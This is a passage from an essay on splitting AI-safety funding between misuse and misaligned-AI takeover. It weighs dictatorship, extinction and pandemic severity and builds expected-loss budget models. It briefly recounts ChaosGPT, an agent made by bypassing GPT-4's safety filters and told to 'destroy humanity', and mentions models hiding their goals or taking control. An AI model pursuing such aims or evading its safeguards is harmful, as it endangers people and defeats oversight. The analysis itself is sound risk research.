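80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, by Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, argues that such a regime would do enormous harm. People willing to seize power may well have other bad traits, and even decent rulers have little reason to stay decent once nobody can remove them. The Khmer Rouge, with unchecked power over Cambodia, killed a quarter of its people in four years. A kinder ruler could still do lasting damage by never questioning his moral views. If the Romans had been able to make their moral views permanent, we might still have slavery.

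The claim that AI could make a dictatorship permanent is harder to assess, because past regimes can't be used to confirm it. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Hadshar says that past tyrannies fell partly because of rival countries, which conquered Nazi Germany and outcompeted the Soviet Union. A ruler of the whole world would have no rivals. If machines did all the work, his subjects couldn't go on strike. He would eventually die, but AI systems might go on enforcing his wishes. Several dictators might also use AI to enforce a permanent division of the world among themselves, though Hadshar isn't sure this is technically possible. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying that AI could create "infinitely stable dictatorships".

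These arguments show how AI could remove the usual causes of a dictatorship's collapse, but they don't rule out new ones. The AI systems that enforce the ruler's wishes could break down or turn out to be misaligned. The scenario therefore partly assumes that the dictatorship is permanent, and a funder should multiply the severity of a permanent dictatorship by the chance that the regime lasts.

Others think such a world might be tolerable. The forum post *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* argues that if AI makes weapons of mass destruction cheap, only a few powerful governments could keep them away from everyone else. Such governments would also be so rich that even slightly altruistic leaders could pay for a very good life for every citizen. 80,000 Hours adds that a completely secure ruler would have less reason to torture dissidents, though it doesn't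 find this particularly reassuring.

A reply to the post objects that people also enjoy dominating others, and that for many this urge is stronger than altruism. It argues that ordinary people gained political rights when firearms let a peasant kill a knight, because the powerful then had to take them seriously. The post itself uses North Korea's nuclear weapons as an example of a weaker party deterring a stronger one, but the reply notes that North Korea's citizens have no comparable way to deter their own government. The reply goes much too far when it welcomes cheap weapons that favour attackers, since a pathogen would kill ordinary people too. But it is right that a comfortable life is insecure if it depends on the goodwill of someone nobody can threaten or remove.

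Loss of freedom can also be measured in deaths, using an invented exchange rate. Suppose that permanently losing all political influence is 5 percent as bad for a person as dying. If all 8 billion people lost it, the harm would equal 400 million deaths, or 40 pandemics that each killed 10 million. But 80,000 Hours points out that almost 6 billion people already live in countries without free and fair elections. If only the other 2 billion lost influence, the harm would equal 100 million deaths, the same figure as in the panel's footnote. That is probably too low, because people under today's dictatorships would lose the hope of ever getting rid of them.

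### Would a human ruler be better than an AI?

A dictator and a misaligned AI would both take control of the future from everyone else, so how much their severity differs depends on what each would do with that control. *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (Davidson, 2025), a rough research note, suggests that the human could be worse. Davidson expects future AI systems to meet human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person would, because people fall far short of those standards and current models are already nicer, more patient and more honest than people.

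But the AIs and people who seize power aren't typical of their kind, and a forum version of the note considers how this affects the comparison. We know roughly how much people's values vary, but an AI's values could be almost anything. So even if the average AI were kinder than the average person, the AIs that seized power might be much worse than the people who did. One commenter there recalls that he and others had previously concluded that human takeover was probably better in expectation than AI takeover.

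The commenter's view seems more likely, since most dictators want people to rule over, and many care about their families and their country. But the evidence on both sides is weak. A funder could reasonably rate a permanent dictatorship a tenth or half as bad as AI takeover, but would need much better evidence to rate it a millionth as bad.

### Is extinction in a class of its own?

Counting only immediate deaths, extinction is 800 times as bad as the pandemic. Many philosophers think the gap is far larger. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people, and one that kills everybody. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though he expected most people to disagree. His reason was that Earth may remain habitable for another billion years,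 and civilisation is only a few thousand years old. Survivors of the first war could rebuild, but if everybody died, nearly all of human history would never happen.

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Nick Bostrom calculated that if a billion people at a time can live on Earth for a billion years, and each lives for a century, there are $10^{16}$ lives to come. By that count, a pandemic that kills 10 million people ($10^7$) is about a billionth as bad as extinction. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) extends the argument to anything that destroys humanity's long-term potential, which Ord calls an existential catastrophe. Besides extinction, this could be a permanent collapse of civilization or an inescapable dystopia.

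The pandemic is only a billionth as bad if it can't itself destroy that potential. Let $D$ be the deaths it causes directly, $F$ the future lives at stake and $e$ the chance that it leads to their loss. Its severity is then

$$s = D + e \times F$$

With $D = 10^7$ and $F = 10^{16}$, the second term is larger than the first whenever $e$ is above one in a billion. So for anyone who counts future lives in full, the ranking depends almost entirely on whether the pandemic could end humanity's future, and hardly at all on the 10 million deaths.

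How much worse extinction is than the pandemic depends on how long humanity would otherwise last. Suppose there is a 0.1 percent chance each year that something else wipes humanity out. The expected future is then about 1,000 years, or 100 billion lives at today's population and lifespan, and extinction would be about 11,000 times as bad as the pandemic rather than a billion times. But the lower figure is right only if we are nearly certain that the danger will never fall. Ord thinks humanity could reach a state in which the risk stays very low, and even a 10 percent chance of that makes the expected future about $10^{15}$ lives.

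Another objection is that our duties are mainly to people who exist. Someone who is never born isn't there to be harmed, and a government would fail its citizens if it let them die for the sake of people a million years from now. Extinction would still be the worst of these outcomes on this view, because it would kill 8 billion people. But a pandemic would again count as 1/800 as bad as extinction, and AI takeover would be about 400 times as bad as the pandemic if half of the people alive died. The view also makes a dictatorship less bad, since it counts only the dictator's living subjects. Giving future people no weight at all seems too strong, because most of us would condemn burying nuclear waste that was certain to poison a city in 300 years.

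Another worry is that numbers this large can outweigh every other consideration. Bostrom calculated that reducing the risk of existential catastrophe by one millionth of one percentage point would be worth at least a hundred times as much as saving a million lives. A funder who relied on such calculations could prefer almost any speculative project to a vaccine that certainly works. Philosophers call an extreme case of this "Pascal's mugging", after a thought experiment in which a stranger demands your wallet and promises an astronomical reward that he almost certainly can't deliver.

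In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas-Groff (2023) denies that worrying about AGI means relying on a tiny probability of a vast loss. He compared advanced AI with things such as human intelligence and corporations, and got starting estimates between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6 for the probability that AGI causes extinction by 2070. People ordinarily insure against risks with probabilities like these. But the chance that one particular grant prevents extinction is far smaller than the chance of extinction, so the concern about tiny probabilities still applies to the foundation's decision. It also applies to misuse, because anyone who says that a pandemic matters mainly for its one-in-a-million chance of ending civilisation is relying on a tiny probability of a vast loss.

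| Outcome | Deaths now | Future lives in full | Permanent loss of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack costing $100 billion | 1/800,000 | Almost nothing, unless it starts something worse | None |
| Pandemic killing 10 million | 1/800 | About a billionth, unless it prevents recovery | None |
| Permanent AI-backed dictatorship | Depends on the ruler | 1/10, if the future loses a tenth of its value | Nearly total |
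| AI takeover, some people survive | About 1/3 | Probably close to 1 | Total |
| AI takeover, extinction | 1 | 1 | Total |

The 1/10 for dictatorship is an example. Someone who thinks a dictator's subjects would have good lives might choose a lower number, while endless cruelty could be worse than extinction. But even a tenth of $10^{16}$ lives is equivalent to 100 million pandemics, so by this standard dictatorship is far closer in severity to takeover than to anything a terrorist is likely to do.

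### Can misuse end humanity's future?

A dictatorship that never ended would be an existential catastrophe by Ord's definition. It is harder to say whether misuse by weak actors could cause one. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts the ways AI could help kill all or almost all of humanity according to who wants it to happen: a military or a corporation, a few people, an AI system, or nobody.

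A few people who wanted to cause human extinction would find it very difficult. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) stress that anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why scattered communities couldn't adapt, shelter or recover, and not just show that the disaster would be enormous. Vermeer's team found that even launching all of the world's 12,000 or so nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors. A combination of pathogens could probably approach 100 percent lethality, but isolated communities would cut themselves off, so the attacker would have to keep hunting them down after society had collapsed. Vermeer also thinks some very powerful greenhouse gases could make Earth uninhabitable, but making enough of them would take a few hundred megatons of secret industrial production.

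Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that an AI that had already taken control could have billions of years to find the last survivors. This is a good argument about AI takeover, but it doesn't apply to a terrorist cell, whose members would probably be dead or in hiding within months. Extinction is therefore much less likely to follow from a pathogen released by weak actors than from a takeover.

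Weak actors might get around this by releasing an AI to cause the harm for them. A month after the release of GPT-4, an open-source project bypassed its safety filters and turned it into an agent called ChaosGPT, with instructions to "destroy humanity". According to *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), it looked up nuclear weapons and posted tweets. A far more capable model with the same instructions could be truly dangerous. Anyone who thinks a rogue AI could overpower humanity can't treat the people who might deliberately release one as harmless.

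Weak actors could also do lasting damage through other people's reactions. Barak's essay describes five kinds of bad scenario: catastrophic misuse, loss of control, a few people taking power, authoritarian countries gaining power over democracies, and what he calls a "hot mess", in which many smaller problems combine. He guesses that if the arrival of AGI goes badly, it will be through a hot mess, much as several causes combined to bring about the First World War.

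In Barak's example, people blame AI for job losses, and then a terrorist group uses AI in an attack that does significant damage but is far from catastrophic. The US government panics and stops companies from releasing new models to the public. The best systems are then used only in secret, for national security and for building better AI. China stops publishing its models and starts its own secret programme. Eventually one side believes it has a temporary lead and is tempted to strike first. Each step is plausible, but the whole sequence is only one of many possible, and Barak offers it only as an illustration.

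The severity of a terrorist attack may depend partly on how it changes the later risk from AI. Suppose an attack causes a pandemic that kills 10 million people and also raises the chance of an AI takeover from 10 to 11 percent, because governments become less willing to cooperate and put less effort into oversight. For someone who counts future lives in full, that increase makes the pandemic about a hundredth as bad as a takeover, instead of a billionth. The paper *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) similarly examines how fairly ordinary AI systems could affect existential risks from other sources.

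An attack might also lower the chance of takeover by frightening governments into regulating AI properly. Barak observes that governments acted quickly on Covid-19 and slowly on climate change, so it is hard to predict how they would respond. On this standard, a small change in the chance of takeover could easily matter more than the direct deaths, and the direction of that change is unknown, so the one-in-a-billion figure is much less reliable than it looks.

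### When weak actors can be ignored on grounds of severity

Three judgements together would justify treating misuse by weak actors, even a terrible pandemic, as negligible beside extinction. The first is that future lives count in full, or nearly so. The second is that society would almost certainly recover from any attack weak actors could carry out, including one that used a rogue AI. The third is that such an attack would not, on balance, make later AI more dangerous. This is harder to justify for someone who cares mainly about people alive now, because an 800-fold gap in severity is small enough for differences in probability and in the effect of extra spending to matter.

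The second judgement is most plausible for cyberattacks, because Barak's reasons for expecting defenders to win apply to much of the damage. It is less certain for biology, where Barak has no clear view of whether AI favours attackers and thinks refusals by AI models mostly give people time to build better defences. The third judgement is close to a guess for both.

Power concentration differs from a pandemic because the harm is that society doesn't recover. Counting future lives makes a pandemic look smaller beside extinction, but it makes a permanent dictatorship look far worse than a count of deaths does. Barak regards a future controlled by "either AI or a small group of unelected humans" as bad even if everybody is well off. If a funder fears AI takeover mainly because the survivors would have no say in their future, they have the same reason to fear a dictator.

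She could still give dictatorship a low severity if she thought that only deaths matter, but then a takeover that spares most people is less severe too. She could also think that the ruler would probably be kind. That is possible, but it would be odd to count on it when power-hungry people are the most likely to seize power. Or she could think that the regime would fall. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that it falls and humanity recovers fully, and a 10 percent chance that the future loses a tenth of its value. The expected loss from such a dictatorship is still $10^{14}$ lives, the same number that 10 million pandemics would take directly.

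## Turning probability and severity into a share of attention

One simple way to divide the money is in proportion to each outcome's expected loss, which is its probability multiplied by its severity. Saeri and colleagues cite ISO 31000, a risk management standard that roughly advises ranking risks by likelihood-weighted impact and then allocating effort in proportion to expected harm. Under this rule, if takeover had ten times the expected loss of misuse, the foundation with ten million dollars would give misuse one dollar in eleven, or about $909,000.

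Expected loss measures the size of a problem, but a grant can only reduce it. If nothing can reduce a danger, money spent on it is wasted, however large the danger is. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their ranking of AI risks rests on "perceived danger, not on a cost-benefit analysis", and that a catastrophic risk nobody can mitigate may call for a different response, such as a moratorium on development.

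A better rule is to put each dollar where it reduces expected loss most. If the next dollar would do more good in alignment research than in misuse safeguards, the foundation should move money towards alignment until the next dollar would do equal good in either. Sometimes the whole budget will have gone to alignment before that happens, and then misuse should get nothing.

### What the next dollar buys

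Funders often estimate the value of the next dollar by splitting it into importance, tractability and neglectedness. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, which builds on a method from the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, defines them so that they multiply together:

- Importance is how much good it would do to solve the whole problem.
- Tractability is the fraction of the problem that people would solve by doubling the effort they put into it.
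- Neglectedness is how little people already spend on it. The less they spend, the larger the percentage increase from an extra dollar.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the world spends $100 million a year on preventing AI misuse and $1 billion on alignment, and that doubling either budget would remove a tenth of the risk it addresses. An extra million dollars would increase misuse spending by 1 percent and remove about 0.1 percent of the misuse risk. The same amount would increase alignment spending by 0.1 percent and remove about 0.01 percent of the takeover risk. The extra million would do equal good in both places if the expected loss from takeover were ten times that from misuse.

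Figures on the actual split between misuse and misalignment are hard to find. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung cite counts in which safety makes up between less than 1 percent and 2 percent of AI publications. That suggests the whole field is small, but it doesn't show how the field is divided.

A lot of work by people who aren't thinking about AI also helps prevent its misuse. Police forces, public health agencies and computer security companies were fighting terrorists, epidemics and hackers long before language models existed. 80,000 Hours usually counts this indirect effort under tractability rather than neglectedness, because doubling a small direct budget achieves less when other people have already tried the promising approaches. Preventing AI misuse can therefore look very neglected and still be a mediocre use of money.

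How people define a problem can also bias the comparison. 80,000 Hours warns that narrow problems tend to look more pressing than broad ones, as malaria does compared with global health in general. For the same reason, "screening orders for synthetic DNA" will probably look better than "alignment". It would be fairer to compare DNA screening with one promising alignment project, such as a test for whether a model is hiding its goals.

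With mitigations, the panel's estimates fell most for the risks that started highest. Saeri and colleagues offer three explanations: those risks may be easier to reduce, people may already be working on them, or they may have had further to fall. We can't distinguish between these from the survey, so the estimates don't directly measure tractability. The experts also didn't estimate what the mitigations would cost, so nobody can work out a reduction per dollar.

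### An illustrative budget

An invented example shows how the rule works when returns diminish. Suppose misuse and takeover each start with a probability of 10 percent, and that $x$ units of effort on either one reduce its probability to

$$p(x) = 0.1 \times e^{-0.2x}$$

Each unit removes about 18 percent of the remaining risk. A unit could be a million dollars or a hundred researchers, as long as it is the same for both risks.

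Let $R$ be the severity of takeover divided by the severity of misuse, and count a misuse catastrophe as a loss of 1. If the funder has already spent $y$ units on takeover and nothing on misuse, a little more effort reduces expected loss at a rate of $0.02 R e^{-0.2y}$ on takeover and 0.02 on misuse. Misuse should get its first money when these are equal:

$$R \, e^{-0.2y} = 1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad y = \frac{\ln R}{0.2}$$

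If takeover is 10 times as severe, $y$ is about 11.5 units. A funder with less than that should spend it all on takeover. A funder with more should spend the first 11.5 units on takeover and split the rest equally between takeover and misuse, because additional spending on either risk then does equal good. With 20 units, 15.8 should go to takeover and 4.2 to misuse.

| Takeover is this many times as severe | Misuse gets nothing until the budget passes | Misuse's part of 20 units | Misuse's part of 40 units |
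|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.5 units | 8.3 | 18.3 |
| 10 | 11.5 units | 4.2 | 14.2 |
| 800 | 33.4 units | 0 | 3.3 |

(Ratios of 2 and 10 would suit a permanent dictatorship half or a tenth as bad as takeover. A ratio of 800 suits a pandemic that kills 10 million people, set beside a takeover that kills everybody, if only immediate deaths count.)

Giving misuse nothing can therefore be correct, but only if the budget is small or the severity ratio is large. With a ratio of 10, the two risks start with a combined expected loss of 1.1. The best split of 20 units reduces that to 0.086, while spending everything on takeover leaves 0.118, about 38 percent more. Dividing the money in proportion to the initial expected losses leaves 0.096. This proportional rule gives misuse too much when the budget is small and too little when it exceeds about 14 units.

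Nobody knows how many of these units the world actually spends, but the result can be stated without them. If both risks respond equally well to effort, misuse should get nothing until the expected loss from takeover has fallen to the expected loss from misuse. With a ratio of 10, work on takeover would first have to cut its probability from 10 percent to 1 percent. With a ratio of 800, it would have to cut the probability to 0.0125 percent, and a funder who accepts that ratio could reasonably doubt that anyone will get it so low.

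The other inputs also matter. If misuse's starting probability were 1 percent instead of 10, a severity ratio of 10 would have the same effect as a ratio of 100, and misuse would get nothing until the budget passed 23 units. If misuse risk responded twice as strongly to each unit, misuse would start getting money at a budget of 8 units instead of 11.5.

### Where a zero comes from

The economist Charles Jones uses a similar curve to ask a larger question: how much of its income a country should spend on reducing existential risk from AI. In his model, the alternative to reducing the risk is ordinary consumption, and part of the risk is beyond anyone's reach. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, derives a condition for spending nothing:

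$$\xi \times T \times W < 1$$

Here $\xi$ is the fraction of the removable risk that spending a full year's GDP would eliminate, $T$ is the number of years before the danger arrives, and $W$ is the expected value of the lives that the removable risk threatens, measured in years of income per person. His baseline values are 0.5, 10 and 0.6, which multiply to 3, so the country should spend something, and the best amount is 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the decade. If the risk were 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, the product would be 0.3 and the best amount would be zero.

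Jones then ran 10 million simulations with a range of values for the uncertain inputs. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP but was zero in 33 percent of runs. That share fell to 15 percent when he gave some weight to a future population the size of today's, and to 13 percent when he ignored future people but let the risk be as high as 10 percent. The zeros came mostly from runs that combined a low risk with ineffective ways of reducing it.

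These results don't show how to divide money between misuse and misalignment. Jones has in mind both a supervirus in the wrong hands and a superintelligence that wipes people out (Gilson 2026). But we can apply a similar test to the first dollar for misuse by comparing it with a dollar spent on alignment research rather than a dollar of consumption.

The effect of a problem's difficulty on its budget is less obvious, because greater difficulty can justify either more spending or less. In Jones's model, the best spending is 7.2 percent of GDP if spending a full year's GDP would remove only 20 percent of the removable risk. It rises to 15.8 percent if that would remove 50 percent, then falls to 12.5 percent at 80 percent, because the country gets most of the benefit sooner and can stop. The illustrative budget follows the same pattern. If takeover were 10 times as severe as misuse and four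 times as hard to reduce, misuse should get nothing until the budget passed 18 units, rather than 11.5, because takeover would remain the larger problem for longer. If takeover were more than 10 times as hard to reduce, misuse should get the first unit. So the difficulty of alignment isn't by itself a reason to give it all the money.

The shape of the curve matters too. For problems of unknown difficulty, Owen Cotton-Barratt argues that expected benefits often grow roughly with the logarithm of the resources invested, and 80,000 Hours thinks returns to whole problems most likely follow this pattern. On a logarithmic curve, the benefit of one more unit is proportional to $V/x$, where $V$ combines the expected loss with how readily it responds to effort, and $x$ is what people already spend. The best split makes this equal for both risks:

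$$\frac{V_{\text{misuse}}}{x_{\text{misuse}}} = \frac{V_{\text{takeover}}}{x_{\text{takeover}}}$$

Spending should then be proportional to $V$. If the two risks respond equally well to effort, this is the proportional rule of ISO 31000, which is right for one kind of curve, the logarithmic one. Misuse always gets some money on this curve, but it can be very little. If the risks are equally likely and takeover is 800 times as severe, misuse gets about $12,500 out of ten million dollars. The logarithm can't be accurate near zero, though, because it would make the first cent spent on any problem infinitely valuable.

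A funder defending a weight of exactly zero therefore has to address how much good the first few grants in particular would do. Those grants may be unusually good if nobody has tried the cheapest safeguards yet. If companies and governments have already paid for those safeguards, as they have for many filters against biological and cyber misuse, the next grant will probably do less good.

### When reducing misuse raises the risk of takeover

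So far, effort on one risk has left the other unchanged. Suppose instead that a measure cuts the probability of a misuse catastrophe by $a$ percentage points and raises the probability of takeover by $b$. It reduces expected loss only if

$$\frac{a}{b} > R$$

If a measure cuts misuse risk by 1 point, the largest acceptable increase in takeover risk is 0.5 points if takeover is twice as severe as misuse, 0.1 points if it is 10 times as severe, and 0.00125 points if it is 800 times as severe. A measure that stays below this limit is better than doing nothing, but the foundation should fund it only if it is also better than the other grants on offer.

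The same comparison applies to alignment research that also helps people misuse AI. If the research cuts the probability of takeover by 1 percentage point, the largest acceptable increase in the probability of misuse is 2 points at a severity ratio of 2 and 10 points at a ratio of 10. At a ratio of 800 the limit would be 800 points. A probability can't rise by more than 100 points, so no increase in misuse could outweigh the benefit.

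An increase of 0.00125 percentage points is 1 chance in 80,000, and no survey or experiment could detect a change that small in the probability of takeover. Someone who accepts a ratio of 800 therefore has to judge from how a measure works whether it would raise the risk that much. Campos's worry about racing has some force here, because a campaign that made a government afraid of a rival's AI could easily raise takeover risk by more than 1 in 80,000. It is much harder to see how checking a DNA supplier's customers would.

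Effects too small to measure can also be favourable. If a misuse safeguard lowers takeover risk by 0.00125 points, perhaps because its monitoring also catches a misbehaving model, its value doubles at a ratio of 800. Measures that reduce both risks pass the test at any ratio, so the funder can pay for them without first settling the severity question.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) works out a similar break-even point for programmes that speed up science. Faster science brings benefits sooner but can also add a year in a dangerous period. To reduce extinction risk on balance, a programme that brings science forward by a year would also have to cut the annual risk by about 2 percent. For comparison, a year of science cuts ordinary mortality risks by about 0.26 percent. The calculation uses annual extinction risks of 0.00016 percent from superforecasters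 and 0.00385 percent from subject experts, a 24-fold difference.

The condition for the trade-off between misuse and takeover doesn't include either starting probability. Two people who disagree widely about how likely takeover is can still agree about a particular measure if they agree on what it changes and how severe the outcomes are.

### What if takeover comes first?

A dictator can only use an aligned superintelligence if misaligned AI hasn't already taken over. To account for this, a funder can multiply the weight of such misuse by the chance that AI takeover doesn't happen. A 10 percent chance of takeover reduces the weight by only 10 percent, while a 95 percent chance reduces it by 95 percent.

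Some forum writers argue that misuse becomes important if alignment is easy, but that avoiding misuse doesn't help if alignment is hard. They still think people need to address both risks if both could cause extinction. That is sensible advice for humanity as a whole, but a funder can't use it to decide how much to spend on each.

The multiplier has less effect on the split than one might expect. With both possibilities included, expected loss is

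$$R \times p_{\text{takeover}} + (1 - p_{\text{takeover}}) \times p_{\text{misuse}}$$

where $p_{\text{misuse}}$ is now the chance of a misuse catastrophe if takeover doesn't happen. Effort against misuse is worth a little less than before, because takeover will make some of it pointless. But effort against takeover is also worth a little less, because some of the worlds it saves will go on to suffer a misuse catastrophe. If both risks respond equally well to effort, as in the illustrative budget, the two reductions are exactly equal and the best split stays the same. By the time misuse gets its first unit at a ratio of 10, takeover has fallen to 1 percent and the multiplier has risen to 0.99.

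So the multiplier of 0.05 is a strong reason to neglect misuse only if the probability of takeover stays near 95 percent whatever anyone does. Someone who believes that should also think alignment research achieves almost nothing, so they can't use the multiplier to favour it over misuse safeguards. They would do better to fund something that might change the odds, such as the halt that MIRI's researchers want.

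Misuse of earlier systems escapes the discount altogether. If a cult uses a model from 2028 to release a virus, people will die whether or not a superintelligence takes over ten years later. Misuse can also come first in a way that affects takeover. A president who used today's kind of AI to end elections would then control the country's most advanced AI projects when the danger of takeover arrived. (Someone almost certain of an early takeover might still value the lives saved from the virus less, because the survivors would have few years left. Jones allows for other dangers in a similar way, by discounting the future that people survive to enjoy.)

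Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, show that when disasters leave survivors, the threat of one can make it more worthwhile to prevent another. In one of their examples, society would give up a third of its consumption to avert a disaster that would otherwise halve its future consumption. If a second disaster of the same kind is also coming, society would give up 40 percent to avert the first, because poorer people value what they have left more highly. The danger of a pandemic may therefore raise the value of protecting the power grid, even though the danger of extinction lowers it.

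Martin and Pindyck also warn against dealing with the worst catastrophe first and then deciding about the rest. If society would pay up to 40 percent of consumption to avert either of the two disasters alone, and averting each would cost 35 percent, then each is worth averting on its own, but paying for both would leave people worse off than paying for just one. With three disasters of different sizes, the best choice can be to avert the two smaller ones and accept the largest. This matters for governments that might spend several percent of GDP, as Jones recommends. The foundation's grants are too small to change what society can afford, so it can use the simpler rule.

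### Errors that change the answer

Anyone who adds up risks from several headings may count a scenario twice, and an impossible total is one sign of this. In the 2025 panel, each of the 24 risks kept at least a 5 percent chance of catastrophe even with mitigations, so they would add up to at least 120 percent. People can also count the same fact twice when they rate a problem. If many others already work on misuse, a funder might mark it down once for being crowded and again because the easy projects are gone. 80,000 Hours avoids this by defining tractability as the effect of doubling existing effort.

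Comparing figures with different thresholds or dates is an equally easy mistake. The panel's 21 percent for weapons and cyberattacks covers five years and includes a loss of $100 billion, while the 3 percent chance of extinction from AI that forecasters gave in a tournament covers the rest of the century and requires everybody to die. The two figures therefore don't show that misuse is seven times as likely as takeover. Readers can spot this mistake when an author compares two percentages without giving a date and a threshold for each.

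The severity estimate also has to match the threshold. A funder who multiplies the panel's 21 percent by the severity of a pandemic that kills 10 million people treats every event above the threshold as being as bad as that pandemic, including a cyberattack that only causes financial losses.

Someone who argues that misuse matters much less than misalignment, and then leaves it out of their plan, is mistakenly treating a low share as zero. If the world spent $1 billion a year on AI safety, a 1 percent share for misuse would be $10 million, as much as the foundation's whole budget.

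Funders can also go wrong by using a single best guess for each input and forgetting how uncertain it was. 80,000 Hours scores problems on a scale where two points mean a factor of ten. It treats a gap of three points or less as a close call and is reasonably confident only when the gap reaches four points, a factor of 100. A severity ratio of 10 equals only two points, so if the two risks are otherwise equal, the comparison is still a close call. A ratio of 800 equals nearly six points. 80,000 Hours also doubts the largest gaps its method produces, partly because an extreme score may come from an unnoticed mistake.

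Averaging doesn't always solve this. Suppose a funder with 20 units thinks the severity ratio is equally likely to be 10 or 800. If she counts a misuse catastrophe as 1, takeover is on average 405 times as bad, and misuse gets nothing. If she counts takeover as 1, misuse is on average about a twentieth as bad, and it gets 2.5 units. Both calculations use the same beliefs, so the choice between them depends on what she is unsure about. If she knows how bad takeover would be but not how much damage a pandemic would do, it makes sense to count takeover as 1. If she doesn't know how much future lives count, neither choice is clearly right, and whether misuse gets nothing depends on which catastrophe she counts as 1.

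The last error is to apply the whole field's share to one person or team. Even if misuse should get 5 percent of all effort, each researcher doesn't need to spend two hours a week on it. 80,000 Hours recommends that a group first work out the best overall allocation, and that each member then ask where they have an advantage over the others. It says the best performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times the impact of the median. A virologist who would be excellent at designing DNA screening and mediocre at alignment research should probably work on screening full-time, even if she thinks takeover is the larger risk.

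A foundation should likewise consider what other funders already spend. Suppose others have spent 18 units on takeover and 2 on misuse, takeover is 10 times as severe, and the foundation has 4 units to add. The best split of all 24 units gives misuse 6.2, which is 4.2 more than it has, so the foundation should give its entire budget to misuse. If others had spent 10 units on each, misuse would already have more than 6.2, and the foundation should give it nothing.
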